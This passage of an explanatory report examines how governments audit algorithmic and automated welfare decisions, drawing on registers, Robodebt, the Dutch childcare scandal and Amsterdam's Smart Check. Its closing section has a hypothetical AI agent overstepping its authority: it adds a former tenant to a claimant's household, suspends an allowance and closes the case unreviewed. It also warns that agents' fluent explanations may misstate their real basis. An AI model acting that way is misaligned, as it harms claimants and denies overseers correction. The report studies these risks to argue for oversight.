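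The standard is government policy, not law, as the technology minister Ian Murray explained in *Government Departments* (2026), a written answer to Parliament. The government enforces it through spending controls, so a team has to promise a record before it gets money for a new tool. This gives the government less leverage over tools it has already paid for. Murray also said that no central system counts every AI tool in use, so nobody can work out what share of them the 125 records cover. The register's search page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, listed 37 organisations in June 2026. Only nine were local councils, although England alone has more than 300. The standard is not mandatory for councils.

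The Dutch register has many more entries. It opened in early 2022 and grew from 675 algorithms in January 2025 to 1,000 that September, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter from a junior minister to the lower house of parliament. The junior minister declined to make registration a legal duty for the time being, and instead asked the central government's internal audit service to test whether the entries were accurate and complete.

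A year later, Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), an article on a news site for Dutch municipalities, described entries as incomplete and algorithms bought from suppliers as a blind spot. Some gaps are deliberate. The justice ministry told the Tweede Kamer that organisations keep an internal record when, for instance, publication could harm a criminal investigation. This exception is sensible, provided an outside auditor can read the record.

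### Why complaints and small samples miss faults

Even a complete register would only tell an auditor where to look. The next problem is finding a fault that affects few cases.

Suppose the matching program at Doyle's agency counts fuel repayments as income in one claim in 500. The agency handles 50,000 claims a year, so 100 are wrong. If one in 20 of the people affected complains, the agency gets five complaints, probably spread over the year and among several officers, and each would look like a dispute about one person's payslips.

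Checking a small random sample may not reveal the fault either. The chance that a single claim is free of it is 499 in 500, or 0.998. The chance that all the claims in a sample of 200 are free of it is therefore:

0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67

If a fault affects 0.2% of claims, an auditor who checks 200 claims at random has a 67% chance of missing it. To reduce that chance to 5%, the auditor would need to check about 1,500 claims, because 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. For other rare faults, dividing three by the fault rate gives the approximate number of claims needed for the same 5% chance.

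These figures assume that the auditor recognises the fault in every affected file. An auditor who notices it only half the time needs to check about 3,000 claims. If the auditor has misunderstood the law, no sample is large enough. Services Australia misunderstood the law on job seekers' penalties, so it could have checked all 985 unlawful cancellations and passed them.

### What complete logs and subgroup tests add

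With a complete log, an auditor can search every case instead of relying on a sample. For each claim, the log should contain the data used and their source, the version of the software and rules, the result, anything an official changed, and any later correction. Once one driver's complaint revealed the problem with fuel repayments, the auditor could list every claim in which the program counted such a payment as income. That would find all 100 people affected, including the 95 who never complained.

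The log also needs to begin before the decision, so that it includes people who gave up on the form or were left waiting in a slow queue because of a risk score. Because the log holds so much personal information, the agency should record who reads it.

Tests by subgroup can reveal a fault that nobody suspects yet, whereas searching a log works only if the auditor knows what to look for. Suppose that 1,000 of the 50,000 claimants receive expenses from an employer, and that all 100 wrong claims belong to them, so the error rate in this group is one in ten. A general sample of 200 would include only about four of these people, but a sample of 29 drawn from the group alone has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong claim.

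People who know the work can suggest which groups to compare, such as claimants with irregular pay or several employers. If an auditor compares 100 groups and uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about five will look different by chance. An auditor who finds a difference should therefore read the case files before accusing anyone of discrimination.

Testing for discrimination may also require data that the agency is not normally allowed to use. An agency can't directly compare error rates between ethnic groups if it has no data on ethnicity. *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority told the finance ministry that the tax office may use sensitive personal data in exceptional cases to check for discrimination. This exception makes sense if the agency keeps the data away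 from the staff and software that decide cases.

### When a contractor owns the system

All these tests are harder to carry out when a company owns the software. Murray told Parliament in *Public Sector* (2025) that suppliers must give departments enough information for their transparency records, with exemptions to protect commercial interests. A public record can reasonably omit some details, but an auditor needs to see much more.

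Idaho first treated its budget formula as a trade secret, and the recipients' lawyers later found serious faults in the records behind it. Caputo proposes that courts handle trade-secret claims through protective orders, which let the judge and, where appropriate, the other side's experts see the material in confidence. Caputo argues that a system so secret that nobody can evaluate it should not make decisions that affect people's rights.

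The access an auditor needs depends on what they want to find out. An auditor can submit test cases to measure how often a model is wrong. Finding out why usually also requires access to the rules or the model's internal workings, and a fault like Idaho's discarded records may show up only in the data used to build the tool. The auditor also needs the version that decided the cases in question, because the supplier may have updated the tool since then.

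Agencies should settle this before they sign a contract. Caputo recommends audit rights, access to data, and portability, which lets an agency move to another supplier. In practice, the contract could require the supplier to:

- give internal auditors, outside auditors and court-approved experts a working test copy, including earlier versions that decided cases still open to appeal
- hand over complete logs in a format that the agency can read without the supplier's software, even after the contract ends
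- announce updates in time for the agency to run its own test cases
- let auditors publish the faults they find, even if the code stays confidential
- impose the same duties on its subcontractors.

The right to publish matters because an expert bound by strict secrecy might find an error and be unable to warn the other people it affects.

A small agency may lack the bargaining power to get contract terms that give auditors access. The Committee of Public Accounts heard concerns that a few large companies dominate the AI market and that departments risk becoming locked in to one supplier. The UK government now has a purchasing system with 598 suppliers, about 85% of them small or medium-sized. More choice should help, but auditors will still get access only if the contract provides it. Central government could write standard terms for every public body to use.

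Public bodies also need people who can use these rights. In a National Audit Office survey that the committee cites, 70% of government bodies said that difficulty recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills was a barrier to adopting AI. About half of the digital and data roles the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. Caputo suggests that governments may need to build their own systems for the most important functions, but this would require even more skilled staff.

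### Should courts defer to an audit?

Suppose the agency has had its software audited, and Doyle still challenges the debt in court. Caputo thinks the audit should count in the agency's favour.

This proposal is meant to solve what Caputo calls the "capability-accountability trap". Governments need expert agencies to deal with complicated matters, but the more expert an agency becomes, the harder it is for judges, legislators and voters to tell whether it is acting well. During deliberations on a 1984 emissions case, Justice John Paul Stevens of the US Supreme Court admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Because courts mostly check procedure, agencies wrote longer records to survive review, and those records made government harder to follow.

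Caputo reads several recent Supreme Court rulings as attempts to escape the trap by making government simpler. In 2024 the court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. In June 2026 it ended Congress's long-standing power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo agrees that government has become too hard to understand but thinks these rulings sacrifice expertise it still needs.

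Under "deference to audit", an agency would have to complete its Model and System Dossier, including the required testing and monitoring, and have an independent auditor confirm that it had met set standards. A court would then presume that the technical part of its decision was reasonable. An agency without such an audit would face more sceptical review. Doyle could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as the treatment of fuel repayments, but not just by saying that software is untrustworthy.

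Caputo wants several kinds of auditor to work together. Units inside agencies would do the first checks. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and the agencies' inspectors general would check from outside. A central office would examine the systems with the greatest impact, much as the White House already reviews major regulations.

The proposal depends on audits staying affordable as systems become more complex. Caputo expects they will, because checking an answer generally costs less than producing it and an agency can reuse a well-designed test. Caputo accepts that the proposal fails if audit costs rise as fast as complexity, since the dossier would then only add paperwork.

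### Letting AI review every case

AI could make audits much cheaper. Caputo suggests that while agencies use it to process claims, their overseers could use it to examine the resulting decisions. Congressional staff, for example, could ask questions about a long record in plain language. An auditor could have an AI system read every file.

In Doyle's agency, a person who needs half an hour per file would take 750 hours to check a sample of 1,500, which would contain about three of the 100 wrong claims. Suppose instead that an AI auditor reads all 50,000 files. It flags 90 of the 100 wrong claims and mistakenly flags 1% of the 49,900 correct ones, or 499. People then take about 295 hours to check the 589 flagged files, and they find 90 wrong claims if they judge each file correctly.

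| | Files people check | Hours of work | Wrong claims they can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1,500 | 750 | About 3 |
| AI reads everything, people check what it flags | 589 | About 295 | 90 |

These detection rates are invented, but even a much worse AI auditor could beat the sample. One that spotted only 30 of the 100 wrong claims would still find ten times as many as the sample. Caputo also hopes researchers will eventually be able to verify directly what an AI system is trying to do and which factors it relied on, but calls this more speculative, and checking files against rules doesn't have to wait for it.

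### How an audit can mislead

The example assumes the AI auditor makes different mistakes from the system it checks. If both treat fuel repayments as income, perhaps because both follow the same badly written guidance, the auditor could approve all 100 wrong claims. This would be worse than checking only a small sample, because officials would believe every case had passed a check.

Using a different model from another supplier helps, but not when both models get the same mistake from the guidance. Lawyers should therefore write test cases with known answers directly from the statute and hide some of them among the real files. People should also check a random sample of the claims that the AI auditor passed. To be reasonably sure that fewer than one in 500 of those claims contains an error, they would need to check about 1,500 and find none. In the example, that would take more hours than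 were saved, although the agency could do it once for each new version instead of every month.

Auditors may also come to serve the interests of the agencies and suppliers they examine. An auditor whose next contract depends on the company it examines has a reason to be lenient. Caputo admits that internal auditors may lack independence or share their colleagues' blind spots. Inspectors general and the proposed central office belong to the executive branch, so the Government Accountability Office is the only public auditor on Caputo's list outside the president's control. For high-stakes systems, an independent body should choose the auditor, keep some test cases secret and publish failed audits as well as successful ones.

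A favourable finding can do great damage, as happened with the Ombudsman's 2017 report on Robodebt. Deanna Amato's case would have been harder to win if the court had been required to presume from that report that the scheme's rules were sound.

A judge may also be unable to tell a good audit from a bad one. Caputo answers that courts would check whether the agency followed the audit procedure, while auditors would check the system itself. But a confused judge could then go with the auditor, much as Stevens went with the agency, and would still be relying on an expert whose work the judge could not assess.

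This objection is serious, but the Idaho case suggests that judges can understand more than it implies. The judge there could see the problem with the discarded records without being a statistician, though he needed someone to obtain the evidence and explain it. A court can likewise ask whether the auditor tested the version in use, whether the tests included people like the claimant, what error rate the agency had agreed in advance to accept, and who paid for the audit.

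The court should also defer only on matters the auditor examined. For example, a court could rely on the inspector general's audit of the disability tool eCAT when a claimant says that an examiner skipped a step. The court would have no reason to rely on the audit when a claimant says that the answer was wrong, because the auditors did not check whether answers were right.

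## Why do learned models and linked systems make control harder?

Learned models and linked systems make control harder mainly because their errors are hard to notice, explain and undo. There is much less evidence that they make more errors than simple software or human officials. Auditors and judges check a decision by comparing it with something else, such as the statute, a source document or a second opinion on the same case, and these technologies often leave them less to compare it with.

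### No written rule to compare with the law

The lawyers who warned about Robodebt only had to compare its formula with the statute, but nobody can check a learned model that way. Suppose a model that selects benefit claims for investigation gives weight to the number of addresses a claimant has had. The statute does not mention addresses, so the weight is neither a right nor a wrong reading of the law. It reflects a pattern in past cases, where people with many addresses more often had problems with their claims.

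An auditor can see how much weight a glass-box model gives to a person's number of addresses and still not know the reason for it. People with many addresses may be hiding a partner's income, or they may be poor tenants who move often and lose their paperwork. Earlier investigators may also have been more suspicious of them. The auditor would have to read case files to find out.

The law can still control what data a model uses and how officials act on its output. For example, a statute can bar certain data, or require an official to find evidence before stopping a payment. A lawyer can check whether the agency follows these rules, as with any other legal rule.

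### Stand-ins for nationality and poverty

Some agencies give a model sensitive data directly. Denmark's "Model Abroad", which looks for people who have left the country but still draw benefits, relies partly on nationality. Amnesty International found that 90% of the cases opened because of it did not involve fraud, according to Fortune's *Denmark renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024). That figure alone does not prove the model predicts badly. If 3% of all recipients were committing fraud, a model that was right one time in ten would do more than three times as well as random selection. But investigators would still pursue nine innocent people for every guilty one, and those people would be selected partly by nationality.

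Removing the sensitive field may not help, because other recorded facts can act as proxies for it. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes an algorithm in Rotterdam that ranked welfare recipients on their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. The design of a benefit can also create proxies. Dutch childcare benefit covers up to 96% of costs for low-income families but only a third for high-income ones, so a rule that selects large payments tends to select poor families.

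An agency cannot find every stand-in by reading the list of fields, because several harmless-looking fields can together reveal information that no single field does. So it also needs subgroup tests like those described earlier.

### Drift as the population changes

A learned model describes the people in its training data. If the population later changes, the model can get worse even though nobody has altered it, a problem known as drift.

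In the earlier example, Doyle's agency retrained its fraud model and expected to hold 17% of claims from people with irregular hours and 6% of other claims. With 10,000 irregular-hours claims out of 50,000, it would hold 4,100 a year. Suppose that casual work spreads until 20,000 of the claims come from people with irregular hours. If the two rates stay the same, the model will hold:

0.17 × 20,000 + 0.06 × 30,000 = 5,200

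Another 1,100 people now have to wait for an investigator, although variable pay has become more common and is probably a weaker sign of dishonesty. Caputo's change trigger would not apply, because the agency has changed nothing. To catch drift, the agency would have to monitor incoming claims as well as the software.

Some agencies are badly placed to look for drift. *Dismantling Digital Cages* (Nouws, Janssen and Dobbe, 2022) studied a group of Dutch public bodies that were developing policies on algorithms, and found that they treated design as a linear process instead of a repeated one. An agency that considers a system finished at launch has little reason to keep checking it. The study rests on ten meetings and four interviews, so it cannot show how common this approach is.

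### Feedback from past enforcement

Fraud models often learn from past investigations, and an agency finds errors only where it looks. Suppose that two neighbourhoods each have 10,000 claimants and that 5% of the claims in both contain an error. The agency has investigated the first neighbourhood much more heavily:

| | Claims with an error | Claims investigated | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
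| First neighbourhood | 500 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Second neighbourhood | 500 | 200 | 10 |

A model that treats every claim without a recorded error as correct will rate the first neighbourhood five times as risky as the second. More data from the same process will not correct this mistake. If the agency divides next year's 1,200 investigations in proportion to risk, it will again investigate 1,000 claims in the first neighbourhood and 200 in the second, find 50 and 10 errors respectively, and conclude that the model was right. If it sends every investigator to the first neighbourhood, it will find no errors in the second.

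Counting errors per investigation would solve the problem in this example, because the rate is 5% in both places, but it would not be enough if investigators also searched harder in the first neighbourhood. Investigating some claims at random, including ones with low scores, is more reliable. This inconveniences people whom nobody suspects, but without it the agency has no fair sample to learn from.

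### One error in every case

Caseworkers make different mistakes. If one caseworker in 100 misreads a rule, the error might affect 1% of claims, and someone may notice that two caseworkers treated the same facts differently. A shared model repeats its error in every case with the same facts, so there is no inconsistency to notice.

Rule-based systems have this weakness too, but their errors are usually easier to describe. Once Arkansas knew that its software had miscoded cerebral palsy, it could list the people affected. A learned model may go wrong only for people with an unusual combination of facts, and the agency may not be able to identify that combination.

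### Ten linked steps and one bad record

Suppose that a claim passes through ten automated steps, that each step is right 99% of the time, and that the steps fail independently of one another. The chance that the whole case is correct is:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

About one claim in ten therefore contains an error. To get 99% of claims completely right, the agency would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

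The steps do not fail independently if they use the same data. Suppose instead that every step works perfectly, but all ten read the same income record, and the record is wrong for 1% of claimants. Each step is still right 99% of the time. For 50,000 claims, the two situations compare as follows:

| | Steps fail independently | Steps share one record |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs, out of 500,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
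| Claims with at least one wrong output | About 4,800 | 500 |
| Claims with all ten outputs wrong | Almost certainly none | 500 |
| Claims that the first two steps both get wrong | 5 | 500 |

Sharing a record is better for most claimants because far fewer of them suffer any error, but 500 people get a wrong answer at every step. Comparing the steps also no longer reveals these errors. If the steps failed independently, comparing the first two would miss only five of the first step's 500 errors. With a shared record, it misses all 500, and the agreement between the steps makes the wrong answers look well supported.

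Nouws and colleagues describe a Dutch woman whose car was registered incorrectly, which eventually led to large, wrongful tax debts at several public bodies. Nobody had told her about the registration, and she could not find out who had made the error or which body could correct it. An appeal to one body might have cancelled one debt but left the incorrect registration, and therefore the other debts, in place.

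### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands' childcare benefits scandal involved both a learned model and shared records. Official investigations spread the blame much more widely than short accounts do, which often blame the algorithm for all of it. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, mentions "an automated system that wrongly accused 20,000 Dutch families", and Lighthouse Reports gives an algorithm a leading role.

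About 583,000 households received the Dutch childcare benefit, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The tax office paid parents in advance, before it could check their claims, and recovered any excess later. This political choice got money to families quickly but made the scheme easy to abuse. From 2011 the office concentrated more on fraud. Pressure to do so grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

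Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the risk model that the office introduced in 2013. Its developers chose several dozen risk factors by comparing correct past applications with incorrect ones. Each factor an application met added to its score, and one factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model also had a self-learning element, so it could change without a programmer altering it. The office approved low-scoring applications automatically. It suspended payments to the families with the highest scores and sent their files to an official, who got no explanation of the score.

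The model did harm of its own, because a family could lose its income before anyone had looked at the file. The data protection authority found that using nationality in the model was unnecessary and discriminatory. But Amnesty International calls the model a small part of the scandal. DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) dates the stopped benefits and repayment demands to 2004–2019, so the practice began years before the model existed.

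Harsh rules turned small mistakes into large debts. The tax office could reclaim all the benefit a family had received because of a missing signature or a late payment of the parents' own share of the costs. If a family it had labelled as fraudulent owed more than €3,000, the office assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let the family pay in instalments. Poorer parents often had the largest debts because they had received more benefit.

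Officials made this worse. The office had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue people whether or not they had done anything wrong. It consistently refused to tell parents what evidence was missing. Staff also searched for suspects by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

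The courts let the harsh approach continue until 2019, when the highest administrative court began to require proportionality. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee that had questioned witnesses under oath published its report, Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), or "unprecedented injustice". The committee blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax office, according to the government's first response, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën en Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020). The cabinet resigned the following month. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

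### How much of the discrimination came from the model?

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used odds ratios to measure how strongly each part of the process affected people of foreign descent. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, published an account of the results. The odds of selection are the number of people selected divided by the number not selected. A ratio of 8.39 means that these odds were 8.39 times as high for people of foreign descent as for people of Dutch descent. The last column uses the institute's own conversion to show roughly how many of every 100 people selected would have been of foreign descent if the two groups had been the same size.

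| How the tax office selected or labelled people | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 | Foreign descent per 100 selected, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team investigating organised fraud | 16.10 | Programme ended | 94 |
| Risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 | 89 |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 | 87 |
| Rule for high allowances and high risk | 5.60 | 3.52 | 85 |
| Fraud blacklist (estimate) | 5.25 | 3.90 | 84 |

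The model was heavily skewed, but the fraud team was even more so. The ratios do not adjust for differences such as income or show how many people each method caught. Still, they make it hard to believe that the office would have treated parents fairly if it had switched off the model and changed nothing else.

The model's complexity also explains little of the delay in exposing it. The data protection authority asked the tax office about nationality in 2017, after a tip-off. The office replied that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of its benefits division admitted that this answer was wrong or incomplete. Any auditor could have understood the nationality factor, which was a yes-or-no field, but the tax office's false answer delayed the regulator.

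The regulator found that the tax office's records of dual nationals were kept unlawfully, but its findings of discrimination concerned the risk model and the searches for organised fraud. The model's nationality factor recorded only whether someone was Dutch. Some press reports blurred these findings. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the tax office still had more than 1.4 million people registered as dual nationals in May 2018, and that this affected their chances of getting an allowance.

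The Dutch tax office's blacklist shows how incorrect records spread. According to the regulator's chairman in Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022), it listed 270,000 people, many of them wrongly labelled as fraudsters for more than six years. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* adds that the tax office had no legal basis for the list and that many entries were incorrect. DutchNews reports that government departments shared the details of parents labelled as fraudsters. A department that received only the label could not tell whether the parent had forged an invoice or forgotten a signature.

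### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam set out to avoid these mistakes. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a learned model that would replace caseworkers in choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can request bank statements and visit applicants' homes, and more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

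Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the safeguards. The developers chose a glass-box model and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and number of addresses. They left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. They consulted the city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte, and both approved. A council of benefit recipients and advocates persuaded the developers to remove some variables, but in March 2022 it called on the city to abandon the project. It argued that a model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

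The city also planned human oversight. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for the model in the Dutch algorithm register, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another would investigate, and a third would make the decision. Staff received training and instructions to counter automation bias.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, although it had no data on nationality. Either some of the 15 facts acted as stand-ins for nationality, or past investigators' judgements were biased, or both.

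Whether a model is biased depends partly on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of those flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
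| Share of people with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 43.9% | 25.9% |

The model looks harder on Dutch applicants in the second row and harder on non-Dutch applicants in the other three. No adjustment could make all four rows equal between the groups. The last row equals the third divided by the share of the group with nothing to investigate, about 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch ones. While those shares differ, equalising the third row leaves the last unequal, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. The shares come from investigators' judgements, so if investigators were harsher on one group, every measure that depends on those judgements is inaccurate.

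The city chose to equalise the third row to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The choice was reasonable but political, and the elected city council heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

The developers reweighted the training data to correct the bias. Among applicants who deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. They did the reverse among applicants who did not deserve investigation. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the second row grew, and so did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Retraining a model can change anyone's score, unlike correcting a written rule, which changes only the cases the rule covers.

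### Why the city stopped

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The bias had reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

The extra investigations are fairly easy to explain. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare recipients. The city could have raised the score needed to flag an application. The reversed bias is harder to explain, even though experts could read the model. Some of it may have been chance. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 100 of 800 men and 122 of 800 women, the gap would be 22%, and chance alone would produce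 a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. His team wanted another 12 months to improve it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with such bias. The project had cost about €535,000.

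Testing worked, since the city found the problem within months and acted on it, but the case is evidence against the idea that careful design is enough. The public record is also misleading. openresearch.amsterdam, a project site, describes the pilot's results as positive, and the register entry still presents the model as fairer and more accurate than staff, two years after the live results contradicted this.

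### What industrial accidents can teach public agencies

Research on industrial accidents helps explain why faults in linked systems are hard to stop. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. The parts of these technologies interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows quickly from another with little slack in which to intervene. Nuclear power stations were his main example.

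Perrow classed welfare agencies as complex but loosely coupled. A mistaken file could sit in a tray for a week, and somebody might notice the error before it did harm. Automation removes much of that slack. The Dutch tax office stopped a family's payments as soon as the model selected the family, and the wrongly registered car produced debts at bodies that had no part in the original error.

His pessimism applies less well to government agencies. Operators cannot pause a reactor accident while they think, but an agency can nearly always delay pursuing a debt or keep paying a benefit while someone checks. Medicaid rules, for example, require care to continue during an appeal. Agencies can therefore link their data without letting each new entry trigger an immediate penalty.

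Green uses Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" to explain why people supervise algorithms badly. The paper also warns that people lose skills they no longer practise. Smart Check would eventually have replaced caseworkers' first look at each application. Caseworkers could take this work back because the pilot was short, but after ten years few of them might have known how to do it.

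Her second warning is that an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, a fraud model that always sends the 1,000 highest-scoring claims to investigators keeps their workload steady, so a manager who watches only the workload would not notice if drift completely changed which people the model flags.

Bainbridge wrote about industrial operators who may have to take over within minutes. Officials usually have longer to intervene, but they get weaker signals that something is wrong. An overheating plant sets off an alarm, but a family wrongly refused a benefit may give up without complaining.

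### Simple systems have done some of the worst harm

Robodebt used only division to raise unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people. Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS, which falsely accused 40,000 people of fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center. Engstrom describes that system as crude. Amsterdam once used a scorecard, first deployed more than 20 years ago, that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

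These cases show that complex systems are not always more dangerous than simple ones. The damage depends more on how many people a system affects, what happens to them and how soon someone stops it. Smart Check, a learned model, lasted a few months, while Robodebt, which used a simple rule, lasted four years. A simple rule is easier to check, but this only helps if officials listen to the people who check it.

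Complexity does not reliably raise the chance of error. Linking two agencies' systems can introduce mistakes, but it can also prevent them because people don't have to enter the same income twice. Smart Check did better than caseworkers in testing but no better in live use.

The difference is much clearer when an agency has to correct its mistakes. After Robodebt, officials could identify the debts that relied on averaging and cancel them. To find every family its model selected because of nationality, the Dutch tax office would have to rescore each old application without that factor, using the version of the model that originally scored it, because the model could change itself. Even then, the office would still miss families who scored highly because of stand-ins for nationality. It would probably do better to compensate everyone the model selected wrongly, without trying to establish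 why in each case.

### Are human decisions any easier to check?

Engstrom takes what he calls a realist view, that automation both causes and cures error and bias. He adds that much of the secrecy around government decisions comes from law rather than technology. American courts, for instance, generally let agencies choose whom to investigate or prosecute, so a person selected on an official's hunch may have no more chance to challenge the choice than a person selected by a model.

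While developing Smart Check, Amsterdam also measured the bias of its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city has since gone back to relying on caseworkers, and has postponed a promised report on human bias several times. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council that opposed Smart Check, agrees that the existing process discriminates and says the council has always said so.

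The realist reply is a good argument for testing caseworkers as strictly as software, but a weak one for adopting a model that performs no better than they do, since the agency would gain nothing and the model would be harder to correct. A model is easier to test than a person in one respect, because an auditor can run the same application twice with a single fact changed and see whether the score changes, while a caseworker may remember the first file. But a caseworker can listen to an applicant's explanation and reconsider, while a score based on 15 recorded facts cannot take that explanation into account.

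In May 2026 a commission in the Netherlands urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, has suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model would also have stand-ins and drift, and could overlook whole groups. But the people it wrongly picked out would get an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from an investigator.

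## What changes when AI agents handle whole cases?

An AI agent can change a person's official record, send letters and stop a payment before anyone has read what it produced. The systems described so far follow steps that people set in advance, or produce a score that staff act on. An agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself. Excélsior's *De copiloto a compañero de trabajo*, a Mexican newspaper article about a study of AI agents, explains that a chatbot can describe how to update a database, while an agent with access and permission can update it.

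Most existing controls apply after a decision is made. With an agent, much of the harm may have happened by then, so an agency has to decide beforehand what the agent is allowed to do and monitor it while it works.

### One change of address

Suppose that Doyle, who still receives the housing allowance, moves to a smaller flat and reports the new address online. The agency has given an agent the goal of processing changes of circumstances, along with access to several databases. The agent then takes these steps:

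1. It reads the form, decides which checks to make and enters the new address in the benefits record.
2. It searches the population register, which still lists the previous tenant, Marsh, at the flat.
3. It adds Marsh to Doyle's household and looks up Marsh's income, which takes the household over the limit for the allowance.
4. It writes to Doyle asking for proof of who lives in the flat within seven days. The letter goes to the old address, because the mailing system copies new addresses only at the end of the month.
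5. When no reply arrives, it suspends the allowance and closes the case.
6. The city's tax system reads the new household record and withdraws Doyle's discount for living alone.

Nobody at the agency has looked at the case. A rule-based system could have made the same mistake only if someone had written a rule treating every registered adult as a household member, and a lawyer could have found that rule. Here the agent made its own plan, and it might have made a different one if Doyle had worded the form differently. William Zhang, a digital specialist at the World Bank, drew a similar contrast with older office automation at a November webinar. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports him saying that agents can improvise and are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can lead to different actions.

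### Authority, reasons, record and review

It is unclear who had the legal authority to suspend Doyle's allowance. Suppose the statute lets an official suspend a payment when "satisfied" that the claimant's circumstances have changed. The agent is not an official, and the official who switched it on had never heard of Doyle. Parliament could authorise software to make this judgement, as Australia's did for its disability scheme. But a power to suspend an allowance would not necessarily cover adding a person to a household record that other public bodies use.

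*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on Australian government departments, also questions whether a department may delegate core functions to autonomous systems that nobody can meaningfully oversee at scale, since the constitution assumes that people hold those responsibilities. The doubt seems serious for the suspension and slight for the new address, which involved hardly any judgement.

The reasons are unclear too. The agent might write to Doyle that the allowance stopped because no proof arrived, which is true, but Doyle needs to know about Marsh. An official could ask the agent to explain its decision and would get a fluent answer. In their typology of government AI, Rystrøm and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect the real basis of a decision, and that their persuasive tone may make officials accept them too easily. A list of the databases the agent searched and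 the entries it changed would be a better source.

The benefits record now shows a household of two. Unless the entry includes its source, the next caseworker or agent to open the file can't tell that software inferred it from an outdated register. The city's tax office has no reason to doubt it either.

If Doyle appeals against the suspension, the reviewer may ask only whether Doyle answered the letter. But the agent did the damage earlier, when it added Marsh to the household, and nobody notified Doyle of that decision. Winning the appeal could restore the allowance but leave Marsh in the household. The tax discount would then stay withdrawn, and the next agent might suspend the allowance again.

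Requiring an official to approve every step would be impractical. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that agents act too quickly and in too great a volume for any accountable official to review each act. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that oversight has to move from finished outputs to the process while it runs. They add that findings about chatbots, whose answers a person can read before using them, do not carry over to agents that act across several systems.

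### What governments are doing

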